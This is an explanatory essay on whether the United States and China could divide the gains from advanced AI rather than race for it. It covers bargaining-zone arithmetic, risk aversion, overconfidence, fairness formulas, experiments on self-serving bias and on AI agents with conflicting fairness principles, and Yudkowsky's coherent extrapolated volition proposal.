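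It is unclear whether a faster race would make war more or less likely. In the opening essay of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that states are most likely to misjudge each other while nobody knows what each state is capable of, and that fast, visible progress would shorten that period. Brundage takes the opposite view, because speed encourages cutting corners and could change the strategic situation within weeks. Kreps assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Many experts now expect it within a decade, so a faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty by less. Kreps also assumes that governments can observe each other's progress, but states racing for a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to hide it.

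States could agree to a *moratorium* if they fear catastrophe enough and can check on each other. If they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each could stop even without trust, as in the last column of the moratorium table. A deterrence regime like MAIM could also force states to stop even if they would prefer to race. But a halt may become less stable as the technology matures. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race early on, when states can see that a rival is far from finishing, and to provoke a sprint when they can see that a rival is close. Giving the loser a larger share would weaken the incentive to sprint.

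The race could end in a lasting balance, in which two powers both have advanced AI and neither dominates the other. This balance would arise on its own if progress were gradual, ideas spread quickly and nuclear deterrents survived. If one side's lead could become decisive, the states would have to maintain the balance deliberately. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese frontier AI laboratory, with equal control and shares of the profits, so that both countries receive the most powerful systems at the same time.

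Two other proposals could support a balance without a joint laboratory. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition, with more resilient AI infrastructure and defences against AI-enabled attacks, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threatening preventive war. A state can begin to build resilience without its rival's consent. Resilience can also reduce the harm from coming second, which makes a rival's progress less frightening.

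Even with a balance, either state could lose control of its AI, and Fearon's main worry is that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction. But neither state could impose its will on the other, so both would still have the power to bargain over the gains.

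## Is there a division that both sides would prefer to racing?

A side has reason to accept a share of the gains only if it prefers that share to its *outside option*, which is what it expects without a deal. For these rivals, the outside option is the expected result of racing. The *bargaining zone* is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to their outside options. If the zone is empty, even skilled negotiators can't find terms that both sides prefer to racing.

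Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives a simple example. Two people can divide $100 if they agree on a split. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each, so neither should accept less than $30. The bargaining zone runs from a 30–70 split to a 70–30 split. Its width, $40, is the total cost of fighting.

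In general, suppose side A would win a fight with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ as fractions of the prize. Both sides then prefer any deal that gives A a share between

*p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ.

There are divisions that both sides prefer to fighting whenever fighting would use up or destroy something they value, provided that they agree on each side's chance of winning, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize.

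An AI race seems to fail the last condition, since two powers can't both be dominant. But they can divide much of what dominance would bring. Fearon notes that rivals can usually make an indivisible prize divisible with payments, concessions on other issues or lotteries, which Mafia families have used to allocate construction contracts. AI models are easier to share, because a copy costs almost nothing. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein and Salib propose a laboratory that would give each country its own version of every model. Computing power to run the models would be scarce, and the two countries would split it roughly equally.

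On the Epoch AI figures given earlier, the United States has 72% of the world's computing capacity and China has about 10%. An equal split of their combined capacity would give each 41% of the world's total, so the United States would have to give up more than two-fifths of its own. That is a large concession, but the alternative is a race that may leave either side with far less than it has now.

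### A gamble worth 100 units

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with the United States and China. Each now controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Both governments think each country has a 50% chance of winning.

Each government values resources by their logarithm, so every tenfold increase adds 1 to their value. One unit is worth 0, 100 units are worth 2, and 10,000 are worth 4. An even chance of 10,000 units or 1 unit is therefore worth 2 on average, the same as 100 units for certain. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, 50 times as much.

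The gamble is worth so little because, on this scale, falling from 10 units to 1 is as bad as rising from 10 to 100 is good. Each side should accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units, so the bargaining zone runs from 1% to 99% of the total.

If a side's chance of winning is *p*, the race is worth 4*p* to it, or

10^(4*p*) units for certain.

This reaches 5,000 when *p* is about 92%. A side with better odds than that would rather race than accept half. If one side's odds are 92%, the other's are 8%, so both accept an even split only if each side's odds are between about 8% and 92%. An American government that was 90% sure of winning should still accept half.

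### How much do the rivals dislike risk?

The zone in this example exists only because the two governments dislike risk. If they valued resources in proportion to their amount, the race would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, half a unit more than an even split, and the zone would disappear. This is because racing in this example decides who gets the resources without destroying any.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that most actors gain less and less from each addition to their wealth, and probably to their power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Bostrom and his coauthors argue that because nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, most actors would benefit from an insurance-like scheme that shared some of the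 winner's gains.

This is persuasive for ordinary people, but governments and company leaders will make the decision. Fearon thinks state leaders usually avoid gambles that could cost them their territory and power, with Hitler as a possible exception. Idealists may be more willing to gamble. Someone who wants to use the resources to do good may think the last thousand units would do as much good as the first, and so see little reason to insure against losing.

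The figure of 100 units also depends heavily on what the loser keeps. Suppose Fearon is right, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that nuclear deterrents would survive superhuman AI, and that the loser could therefore keep 1,000 units, leaving the winner with 9,000. The race would then be worth 3,000 units to each side instead of 100. The zone would be much narrower but still wide, running from 30% to 70%. If the winner would share nothing, rivals have more reason to cut safety, as in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, but cautious rivals also have more reason to settle beforehand.

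Growth can also make rivals less greedy. Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) compares a 50% rise in total resources with a thousandfold rise. Suppose two states start with equal resources, value them by their logarithm, and can agree to stay equal. One considers demanding 90% of the enlarged total instead, at the risk that talks will collapse and leave it with only what it has now. If resources are about to grow by 50%, the demand is worthwhile as long as the risk of collapse is below 59%. If they are about to grow a thousandfold, the risk must be below 8%. An equal share would then already give the state 1,000 times what it has, and raising that to 1,800 times would add too little value to justify a larger risk of getting none of the growth.

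Drexler accepts that this won't satisfy a state that wants status or power over others. A government that cares only about being stronger than its rival loses whatever the rival gains, however large the total. For such a government, the main reason to make a deal is that racing is dangerous.

### What does the danger add?

Suppose the two governments value resources in proportion to their quantity, but racing has a 20% chance of destroying everything and a deal would remove that danger. Racing is then worth about 4,000 units to each side, which is 80% of about 5,000. This reopens the bargaining zone, because both sides would do better than racing under any division that gives each of them between about 4,000 and 6,000 units.

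As in Fearon's example, the zone is as wide as the expected loss, here 20% of the total. Unequal odds move the zone without changing its width. If the United States has a 70% chance of winning, the race is worth 5,600 units to it and 2,400 to China. The American share would then have to be between 5,600 and 7,600, so the United States would reject an even split. Two risk-neutral sides would both accept an even split only if neither had more than a 62.5% chance of winning.

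The 20% risk is an assumption. With the 15% used in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the zone would be 1,500 units wide, and with the 5% to 10% that researchers give in surveys, it would be 500 to 1,000. A deal may also leave some of the risk in place. If it cut the risk from 20% to 5%, each side would need at least 4,211 units to make up for the remaining risk, and the zone would shrink to about 1,580 units. If the rivals agreed on shares but kept building as recklessly as before, the zone would disappear. A deal on shares is therefore worth nothing to governments that don't mind risk unless it also slows the race or at least makes it safer.

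In the model in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of a catastrophe did not affect the decision to deploy, because each state expected its rival to deploy anyway. Here the alternative to racing is an agreement that binds both sides, so avoiding the danger counts as a gain from the deal.

Danger matters even more to governments that dislike risk. A government that valued outcomes by their logarithm would refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance of total destruction, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But suppose it considers disaster only as bad as defeat, which leaves it with 1 unit. A 20% risk of disaster then reduces the value of a race at even odds from 100 units to 40.

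### What happens as one side pulls ahead?

The table uses Forethought's example again, with logarithmic values and no danger. It shows the smallest amount each side would accept and how much of the 10,000 units is left over, which Forethought calls the surplus.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the laggard accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
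| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Some deal is possible until one side is certain to win, but the terms become very unequal as one side's chance of winning approaches 100%. A leader with a 99% chance would insist on at least 91% of everything.

Waiting shrinks the surplus on average, though the surplus can grow if the laggard catches up. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and next year's news is equally likely to raise this to 95% or lower it to 65%. (The two have to average 80%, because a side that expected its odds to improve overall should already have raised its estimate.) The surplus is 8,409 today, and would fall to 3,689 if the leader's chance rose or grow to 9,577 if it fell. The average is 6,633, about 1,800 less than today, because the surplus curve is flat near even odds and steep near certainty.

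The leader may still want to wait. If the sides always split the surplus equally, the leader gets 5,789 units by settling now. Waiting for the news gives it an even chance of 8,154 or 5,187, which it values as highly as 6,503 for certain. The laggard gets 4,211 by settling now and values waiting at only 2,981. These two values of waiting add up to less than 10,000, so the laggard can get an early agreement by offering the leader a larger share. If it offers the leader 6,700 units today and keeps 3,300, both do better than by waiting.

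Forethought concludes that both powers should settle as early as possible, but this depends on their dislike of risk. If twice the resources are worth exactly twice as much to them, and they want a deal only to avoid a 20% chance of disaster, the surplus from a deal is 2,000 units no matter how far ahead one side is. Delay would still be harmful if part of the danger came while they waited.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also suggests that states' incentives to sign may be sensitive to the gap between the leader and the next state. Some laboratory evidence indicates that unequal strength makes agreement harder. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2017), people bargained under the threat of a fight. Unequal strength made conflict more likely when the players made their own demands, but made no difference when a mediator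 proposed the split. This suggests that an outside proposal might help unequal powers, although these players were not governments and were not building anything dangerous.

### What if both sides expect to win?

So far the rivals have agreed on the odds. Now suppose each gives itself a 95% chance of winning. With logarithmic values, each demands at least 6,310 units. Together they demand at least 12,619, but only 10,000 are available, so no division satisfies both.

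The next table shows the least each side would accept in four cases. A deal is possible if that amount is below 5,000. In the logarithmic column, disaster is as bad as defeat.

| Each side's estimate of its own odds | Risk of disaster | Logarithmic value | Proportional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 20% | 40 | 4,000 |
| 95% | 0 | 6,310 | 9,500 |
| 95% | 20% | 1,096 | 7,600 |

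Governments that strongly dislike risk can be very overconfident and still make a deal. With no risk of disaster, the zone of divisions that both prefer to racing disappears only when both put their own chances of winning above about 92%. If both put them at 95%, a 3% risk of disaster is enough to restore the zone. Governments that value resources in proportion to their amount can be much less overconfident before a deal becomes impossible. With a 20% risk of disaster, the zone disappears once both put their chances above 62.5%, and at 95% each it would take a risk of about 47% to restore it.

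*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) suggests that governments are likely to be overconfident. It reports a survey in which 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements to which the officials gave a 90% chance were true only about 57% of the time. The officials were especially prone to believe false statements, which may help explain why both sides in a war often expect to win.

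Suppose two governments each think they have a 90% chance of winning a race, and value resources in proportion to the amount they get. If the race carried no risk of disaster, each would demand 90% of the gains, for a total of 180%. If each corrected its estimate to 57%, their demands would total 114%, and a 13% risk of disaster would be enough to make a deal possible.

But these were quick answers to a survey, and careful analysis may do better. The same article cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Two minutes of training also significantly reduced the surveyed officials' overconfidence. The survey included no Chinese officials.

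AI capabilities are unusually easy to misjudge. Rendall and colleagues point out that they can't be counted like missiles and that tests of them are imprecise. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that systems that work well in controlled conditions often fail against an adversary, so even a real technical lead may not bring victory. This uncertainty gives each side good reason to doubt its own estimate, but it also makes wishful thinking easier for both.

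Rivals who misjudge their odds of winning can miss a deal that both would still prefer to racing. Fearon argues that rational leaders should know there is only one true probability of victory, whatever their own estimates. Two rivals can't both have a 95% chance of winning, so each should lower its estimate when it sees that the other is confident, unless it has information that the other lacks.

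### Should rivals settle before they understand the stakes?

The drawback of an early deal is that people decide before they know what they are giving up. Forethought compares this with Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A government might likewise give up most of its claim to future resources because it can't yet imagine a use for them, and later conclude that this was a mistake even given what it knew at the time.

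Waiting can also settle the matter, because if one side wins while the other is still reflecting, the winner can decide everything alone, and it may not have reflected either. A deal on shares leaves each side free to change its mind about how to use its share, and lets the two trade later if they come to value different things. It also keeps more than one set of values represented, which is useful if nobody is sure which values are right.

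This reply is weaker for deals that settle more than each side's share. A comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum discussion of Forethought's paper, proposes that the United States and China jointly build one superintelligence aligned to "the good". That would avoid dividing the gains, but the two countries would have to decide what is good before they had time to think about it.

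Among other safeguards, Forethought suggests that rivals could limit a deal to resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and negotiate the rest later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth. But a temporary deal gives up much of the insurance against losing the race. If the deal expires when one side has a 95% chance of winning, that side will demand at least 63% of the remaining resources. The race could also restart as the deal nears its end.

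The parties could instead agree to cancel a deal if a future AI judge finds that the deal's terms were unwise given what the parties could have known when they signed. The judge would have to ignore how the race turned out, because the deal would be worthless as insurance if the side that ends up owing the other could cancel it out of regret.

Another safeguard is to commit only part of the resources. Suppose the rivals in Forethought's example guarantee each other 2,000 units and leave the other 6,000 to the winner. The winner then gets 8,000 units and the loser 2,000. At even odds, that gamble is worth as much to each side as 4,000 units for certain, compared with 100 for the original race and 5,000 for a full even split. Guaranteeing each side a fifth of the total therefore provides most of the benefit while leaving most of the resources uncommitted. For governments that don't mind risk,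 the guarantee helps only if having less to lose makes both sides more careful.

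## Which division would be fair, and what happens when rivals answer differently?

When the bargaining zone is wide, both sides prefer many deals to racing, but they still have to choose one. Each side does better under some of these deals than others, so each needs a reason why the other should accept less, often a claim about fairness.

### Five principles

The simplest principle gives every party an equal share. Goldstein and Salib apply it to their proposed joint laboratory. Equal shares require no measurements, but the result depends on who counts as a party. If the parties are the American and Chinese governments, each gets half. If the parties are the developers, and there are four American companies and one pooled Chinese project, the American companies together get 80%.

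Giving every person an equal share would lead to a different division, since that principle offers no reason to count only Americans and Chinese people. Americans make up about 4% of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive, and Chinese people about 17%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, takes a similar view in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he argues that the programmers of a superintelligence deserve no larger vote on its goals than anyone else.

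Sharing by need gives the most to those who have least. Utilitarians, who want the largest total well-being, often favor this because extra resources usually do more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Average incomes are much lower in China than in the United States, so China would get more under this rule than under an equal split per person. Poorer countries that aren't in the race would have an even stronger claim.

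Sharing by contribution rewards the people who did the work or paid for it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, uses this principle in a safeguard that gives people who contributed to building a superintelligence a special vote, weighted by how much they contributed. It is hard to decide what should count as a contribution. Counting computing capacity would favour the United States, but counting advanced chip manufacturing would give Taiwan a large share.

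Finally, each side's share could reflect its bargaining power, meaning what it could get without a deal. A commenter on the Arbital page defends a version of this, arguing that if the purpose of sharing is to avoid a conflict, the natural approach is to give everyone enough influence that nobody gains by breaking away. Strong parties are more likely to accept such a deal. But a stronger side gets a larger share however it acquired its strength, so both sides have a reason to keep racing while they talk.

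### Three formulas for sharing the gains from a deal

Economists have turned several ideas about bargaining into exact formulas. Three well-known formulas use how much each side gains from a deal compared with its outside option. Side A's gain is *a* and side B's gain is *b*. Both are gains in value, which need not be proportional to the resources a side receives.

John Nash proposed in 1950 that the sides choose the deal that makes

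*a* × *b*

as large as possible. To find it, negotiators would keep moving resources from B to A for as long as each transfer raised A's gain by a larger percentage than it lowered B's.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky suggested in 1975 that each side should get the same fraction of the most it could hope for:

*a*/*a*ₘ = *b*/*b*ₘ.

Here *a*ₘ is A's gain from the best deal for A that B would still accept, and *b*ₘ is B's gain from the best deal for B that A would still accept.

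The *equal-gains* formula, which Kalai defended in 1977, makes the two gains the same:

*a* = *b*.

All three formulas are impartial, in the sense that if A and B exchanged positions, they would exchange shares as well. When the two sides are in identical positions, as in Forethought's example with even odds, all three formulas give an even split. When the sides are unequal, the formulas give different splits.

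### One unequal race

Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning the race in Forethought's example. As before, the winner gets 10,000 units, the loser gets 1, and every tenfold increase in resources adds 1 to a side's value. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to A, as much as a guaranteed 631 units. It is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to B, as much as a guaranteed 16 units or so. Both sides therefore prefer to racing any deal that gives A between 631 and 9,984 units and B the rest.

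The table shows what different principles recommend. The rows for population and computing capacity assume that A is the United States and B is China.

| Principle | A's units | B's units | A's gain in value | B's gain in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per person | 1,950 | 8,050 | 0.49 | 2.71 |
| Equal shares per party | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6,511 | 3,489 | 1.01 | 2.34 |
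| Nash | 6,885 | 3,115 | 1.04 | 2.29 |
| In proportion to the odds of winning | 7,000 | 3,000 | 1.05 | 2.28 |
| In proportion to computing capacity | 8,780 | 1,220 | 1.14 | 1.89 |
| Equal gains in value | 9,755 | 245 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The numbers only illustrate the principles, since nobody knows the real odds or how governments value resources. But all seven divisions lie within the bargaining zone, so both sides would prefer any of them to a race.

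The equal-gains rule produces the most unequal division in the table. It multiplies the value of each side's outside option by about 15.5, so A goes from 631 units to 9,755 and B from 16 to 245. B's outside option is worth so little that even a small amount is a large proportional gain. If the sides measured gains in units instead, each would gain about 4,677, and A would end up with 5,308. Two negotiators who sincerely agree on equal gains could therefore still differ by about 4,450 units over A's share, because they measure gains differently.

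Suppose A insists on equal gains in value while B insists on an even split. Their claims total 14,755 units, but only 10,000 are available, so the talks fail. A has turned down 5,000 units for a gamble it values at 631, and B has turned down 245 units for a gamble it values at 16.

Self-interest would often prevent this. If B offers an even split, A should hold out for its Nash share of 6,885 only if it puts the risk of the talks collapsing below about 13%. If A offers B its Nash share of 3,115, B should hold out for half only if it puts that risk below about 8%. But a government that believes it is defending a principle may accept a much bigger risk.

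Some principles fall outside the zone. Dividing equally among everyone in the world would give the United States about 410 units, less than the 631 it can expect from racing with a 70% chance of winning. An American government that cared only about its own share would therefore refuse.

The formulas give different results here only because the governments dislike risk. If the governments valued resources in proportion to their amount and wanted a deal only to avoid a 20% risk of disaster, all three formulas would give A 6,600 units, the middle of the zone. A strong dislike of risk makes many more deals possible, which also gives the two sides more to disagree about.

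Each formula has awkward consequences that a dissatisfied government could cite. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists properties that each formula has or lacks, and the unequal race shows why these properties matter.

An equal-gains division requires someone to compare how much the two governments value resources. If every tenfold increase in resources were worth twice as much to A as to B, A's share would fall from 9,755 to 7,662 units. Each government would therefore have a reason to understate its gain from the deal.

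The Kalai-Smorodinsky formula needs no such comparison, but its answer can depend on deals that nobody would choose. For example, the formula gives A 6,511 units when there is no treaty. If a treaty forbids A to hold more than 8,000 units, A's share drops to about 5,810, even though 6,511 is within the limit, because the treaty lowers the most that A could get.

Nash's formula avoids both problems, but Stastny and colleagues note that it can leave one side worse off when there is more to share. It also rewards strength and ruthlessness, which is a bigger problem for the race. If A raises its odds of winning from 70% to 80% before the talks, its Nash share grows from 6,885 to about 7,850 units. If A keeps its 70% odds but would leave a defeated B with 0.01 units instead of 1, its share grows to about 7,670, because B now has more to fear from a race. B could reasonably object to giving up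 more because its rival would be crueller. An even split gives A nothing extra in either case.

### When the negotiators follow different principles

Stastny and colleagues define *normative disagreement* as "differences over principles for selecting among mutually beneficial outcomes". They expect it to matter when AI systems negotiate for people. For example, two companies might each train a system to bargain for it without first agreeing on what counts as fair.

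Their simplest example is a game in which two friends choose separately between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first friend gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets any points.

Someone who wants the largest total would choose Bach, which gives the friends 5 points together instead of 4. Someone who cares most about the worse-off friend would choose Stravinsky. Someone who follows Nash's formula would toss a coin that both friends can see, which gives the first 3 points on average and the second 1.5. All three principles are impartial, but if each friend acts on a different one, they may end up at different concerts.

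Impartiality rules out some demands. If one deal gives the two sides 15 and 10 points and another gives them 1 and 11, no impartial principle recommends the second. But in the unequal race, A's share ranges from 5,000 to 9,755 units depending on which impartial rule is used.

The researchers tested whether such clashes are a problem in practice by training simple AI agents separately and then pairing them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar coin-collecting game, where only one outcome counts as cooperation, the agents usually cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In the repeated concert game and a coin-collecting game with unequal rewards, they did somewhat worse with new partners that followed the same principle, and generally much worse with those that followed a different one.

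In the unequal coin game, two players move around a grid on which two coins appear at a time. Both players must step on the first coin together to collect it, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the player whose colour matches the second coin can collect it. The players earn the largest total by always taking the shared coin. Under a principle that also penalises inequality, the player who benefits less can sometimes take a coin alone.

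The table gives the scores for one training method. A score of 1 means the best possible result according to at least one of the two principles, and 0 means cooperation failed. The two agents play different roles, so it matters which agent follows which principle.

| One agent accepts | Other accepts largest total only | Other accepts less inequality only | Other accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
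| Largest total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the principles clashed, the agents scored 0.12 if the player who benefits more from the shared coin wanted the largest total and its partner wanted fairness, and 0.92 if the principles were swapped. The low score is probably due to one agent punishing the other. The training method, a form of tit-for-tat, makes agents retaliate when a partner stops cooperating, and the player who wanted the largest total may have mistaken its partner's solo coin for cheating when the partner was trying to be fair. With the principles swapped, the player who benefits less never takes a solo coin, so neither player has anything to punish.

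In the repeated concert game, the agents didn't mistake the clash for cheating, but they had no way to respond to it. Another training method specified no principle, and different runs of it settled on different concerts, so even copies of the same learning program could fail to cooperate.

The proposed remedy is to let agents accept more than one principle. A flexible agent starts with one principle from its list and picks again if its partner seems to be following a different one. It retaliates only against real cheating. The bottom row and the last column of the table show the results. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the other flexible raised it to 0.91. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no principle in common.

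A stubborn partner can exploit a flexible agent, because an agent that accepts either principle ends up following whichever one its partner insists on. In the unequal race, if B would accept either an even split or equal gains and A accepts only equal gains, B ends up with 245 units instead of 5,000. Each side therefore has a reason to accept only its favourite principle, and if both do this, they are back in deadlock. The researchers prove that better training can't fully remove the trade-off between cooperating with different partners and being hard to exploit.

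Human negotiators can explain why a demand is fair and propose a compromise, which these agents could not do. But each agent knew exactly what its partner wanted, and governments seldom know that about their rivals. The experiments show how two agents that both want to cooperate can fail because their principles of fairness conflict, but we can't infer from them how often governments would fail for the same reason.

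### Why do people find their own share fair?

The comment on the Arbital page includes an invented quarrel over how much influence each person should have on a superintelligence. Carol, who is rich, wants to base influence on existing power, while Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. Each prefers a rule that would benefit her. Psychologists call this tendency a *self-serving bias*, and it makes people more likely to disagree about which principle is fair.

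*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an early demonstration by Messick and Sentis. Participants said how much a person should fairly get for ten hours of work if someone else had got $25 for seven. Pay in proportion to hours would be $35.71, and equal pay would be $25. The average answer was $35.24 among participants who were told that they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 among those who were told that somebody else had.

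Babcock and her colleagues then studied how this bias affects negotiations. They put 98 business students into pairs and gave each pair the same lawsuit to settle, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages of evidence. They knew that a judge had already ruled on it, but not that the judge had awarded $30,560.

Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award, with a reward for accuracy, and named a settlement they considered fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree. They made sealed offers every five minutes, and each student paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every round without a settlement. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied. The results counted towards the students' grades.

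In 23 of the 49 pairs, the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average gap between the two guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Without the list, motorcyclists usually expected a higher award than drivers did, although both had read the same pages. Across the whole experiment, the gap between their expectations averaged $41,800 in pairs that failed to settle and $6,562 in pairs that settled.

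Warning people about the bias did not help. In earlier work by the same researchers, students who learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. A government that asks its negotiators to be fair-minded may therefore achieve less than one that makes them write out the best case against their own position.

However, the main result is about predictions, not directly about fairness. The students who listed their weaknesses may have settled because they expected a less favorable ruling from the judge, just as a government might settle after lowering its estimate of its chances of winning a race. The experiment was also small, with nine pairs failing to settle without the list and one failing with it.

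*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier experiment by the same team, with the economist Colin Camerer, that tested whether taking a side causes the bias. Some participants learned whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver before they read the case. Others learned it only after they had read the case, predicted the award and judged what was fair. Everyone knew their role when they negotiated, so any difference had to come from reading the evidence as one side or the other. Participants who knew their role from the start settled less often.

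Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment. Knowing one's role early again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. One of their statistical tests favoured there being no effect, although they consider the replication a success. They found that the effect came entirely from participants giving more weight to the legal arguments that favoured them. Together, the two experiments suggest that the bias contributes to failed negotiations, but probably less than the original results indicated.

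Two features of the AI race might make the bias worse. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' views of a fair deal were more biased. Those views became more biased when the negotiators had more background information, and when a strike would cost one side more than the other. The United States and China have a lot of background to argue about, and a race would hurt one more than the other.

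Unequal outside options can also distort people's sense of fairness. *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* (Kohnz, 2006) models a negotiation in which one side makes a single offer that the other can only accept or refuse. Talks break down in this model because the proposer doesn't realise that its view of fairness is biased. If it did, it would know that an offer it considered generous might seem insulting to the other side.

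*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews some evidence from real negotiations, in a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides commonly justify a salary by pointing to similar districts, so researchers asked each side which districts it considered similar. Each side chose districts that favored its own position, and this bias was linked to failed negotiations. Autor points out that the study was not an experiment, so something else may have caused both the bias and the disputes. Governments bargaining over AI would have just as much choice of comparison, since one could point to its population and the other to its data centers.

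The results for participants who learned their roles late suggest that one way to limit the bias is to choose a principle before anyone knows whom it will favour. The United States and China already know which country is larger and which has more chips, but neither government knows what people would want if they understood the world much better than they do now. Yudkowsky's proposal uses that uncertainty.

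### Could an AI that serves everyone end the quarrel?

Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", which he calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. The AI would make this kind of correction for everybody, and would consider moral arguments as well as facts.

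The AI would then look for wishes that people still shared after these corrections, and act on those. It would consider how strong and settled a wish was as well as how many people held it, so a strong, settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. It would also need more agreement to steer the world towards a particular future than to prevent something terrible. If people's corrected wishes favoured a different procedure, the AI would adopt that one instead.

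Yudkowsky says that one of his aims is to avoid giving people a reason to fight over how the first superintelligence is set up. If every project would build an AI that served everyone's considered wishes, it would matter much less which finished first, and the winner's advantage would be close to zero. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, publicly known capabilities and μ = 1, reducing the winner's advantage from 0.95 to 0.05 lowers the risk of disaster from 65% to 5%.

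Enemies might accept the same procedure because each expects it to favour them. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever and cautious enough to build a superintelligence safely. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American building one. He would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, but he might agree to distrust his present opinions and include the considered wishes of the whole world. The programmers believe that people who understood more would embrace Islam, so they can follow that advice themselves.

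Arbital compares this with two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a number into an AI, but both might let the AI work out the mass from the evidence. They will accept this more easily before they see the answer. In the lawsuit experiment, each side's optimism about the judge made it less willing to settle, because the judge would decide the case if they didn't. Here the rivals would settle by agreeing to let the AI act as judge, so the same optimism makes agreement easier.

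Yudkowsky was not sure that the argument worked. He set aside people who simply want to own the world and projects too careless to doubt their own wisdom, and said he didn't know whether the remaining projects would still have something to fight over.

A rival would also have to believe that the winner would build such an AI. This is hard to promise convincingly because, according to Arbital, the procedure is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at superintelligence. It recommends giving the first system a limited task and leaving the wider project for later. Until then, rivals would have to trust a winner that held all the power.

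The safeguards create further grounds for suspicion. A mistake could be fatal if the builders never look at what the AI plans to do, but if they look, they will be tempted to overrule whatever they dislike. Yudkowsky considers appointing a single "Last Judge", who would see the planned outcome and could answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests predicting what the project's contributors would want and using that prediction to approve or reject the plan for everyone. If the plan is rejected, the AI would draw up a second one that leaves out any wishes to seize power with no concern for others. If that is rejected too, the AI would shut down.

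The veto is meant to protect against a selfish majority, such as one that would happily keep artificial minds as slaves. But a rival that lost the race would have contributed nothing to the winning project and would have no say in the veto, which restores some of the reason for wanting to win. Yudkowsky also accepts that the builders' choice of starting definitions could have a huge effect on where humanity ends up.

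Even a completely trustworthy process might offer powerful people too little. The commenter on the Arbital page objects that giving everyone equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved in AI, so it seems a poor way to prevent conflict with them. The American government in the unequal race is in the same position when it turns down its 410 units.

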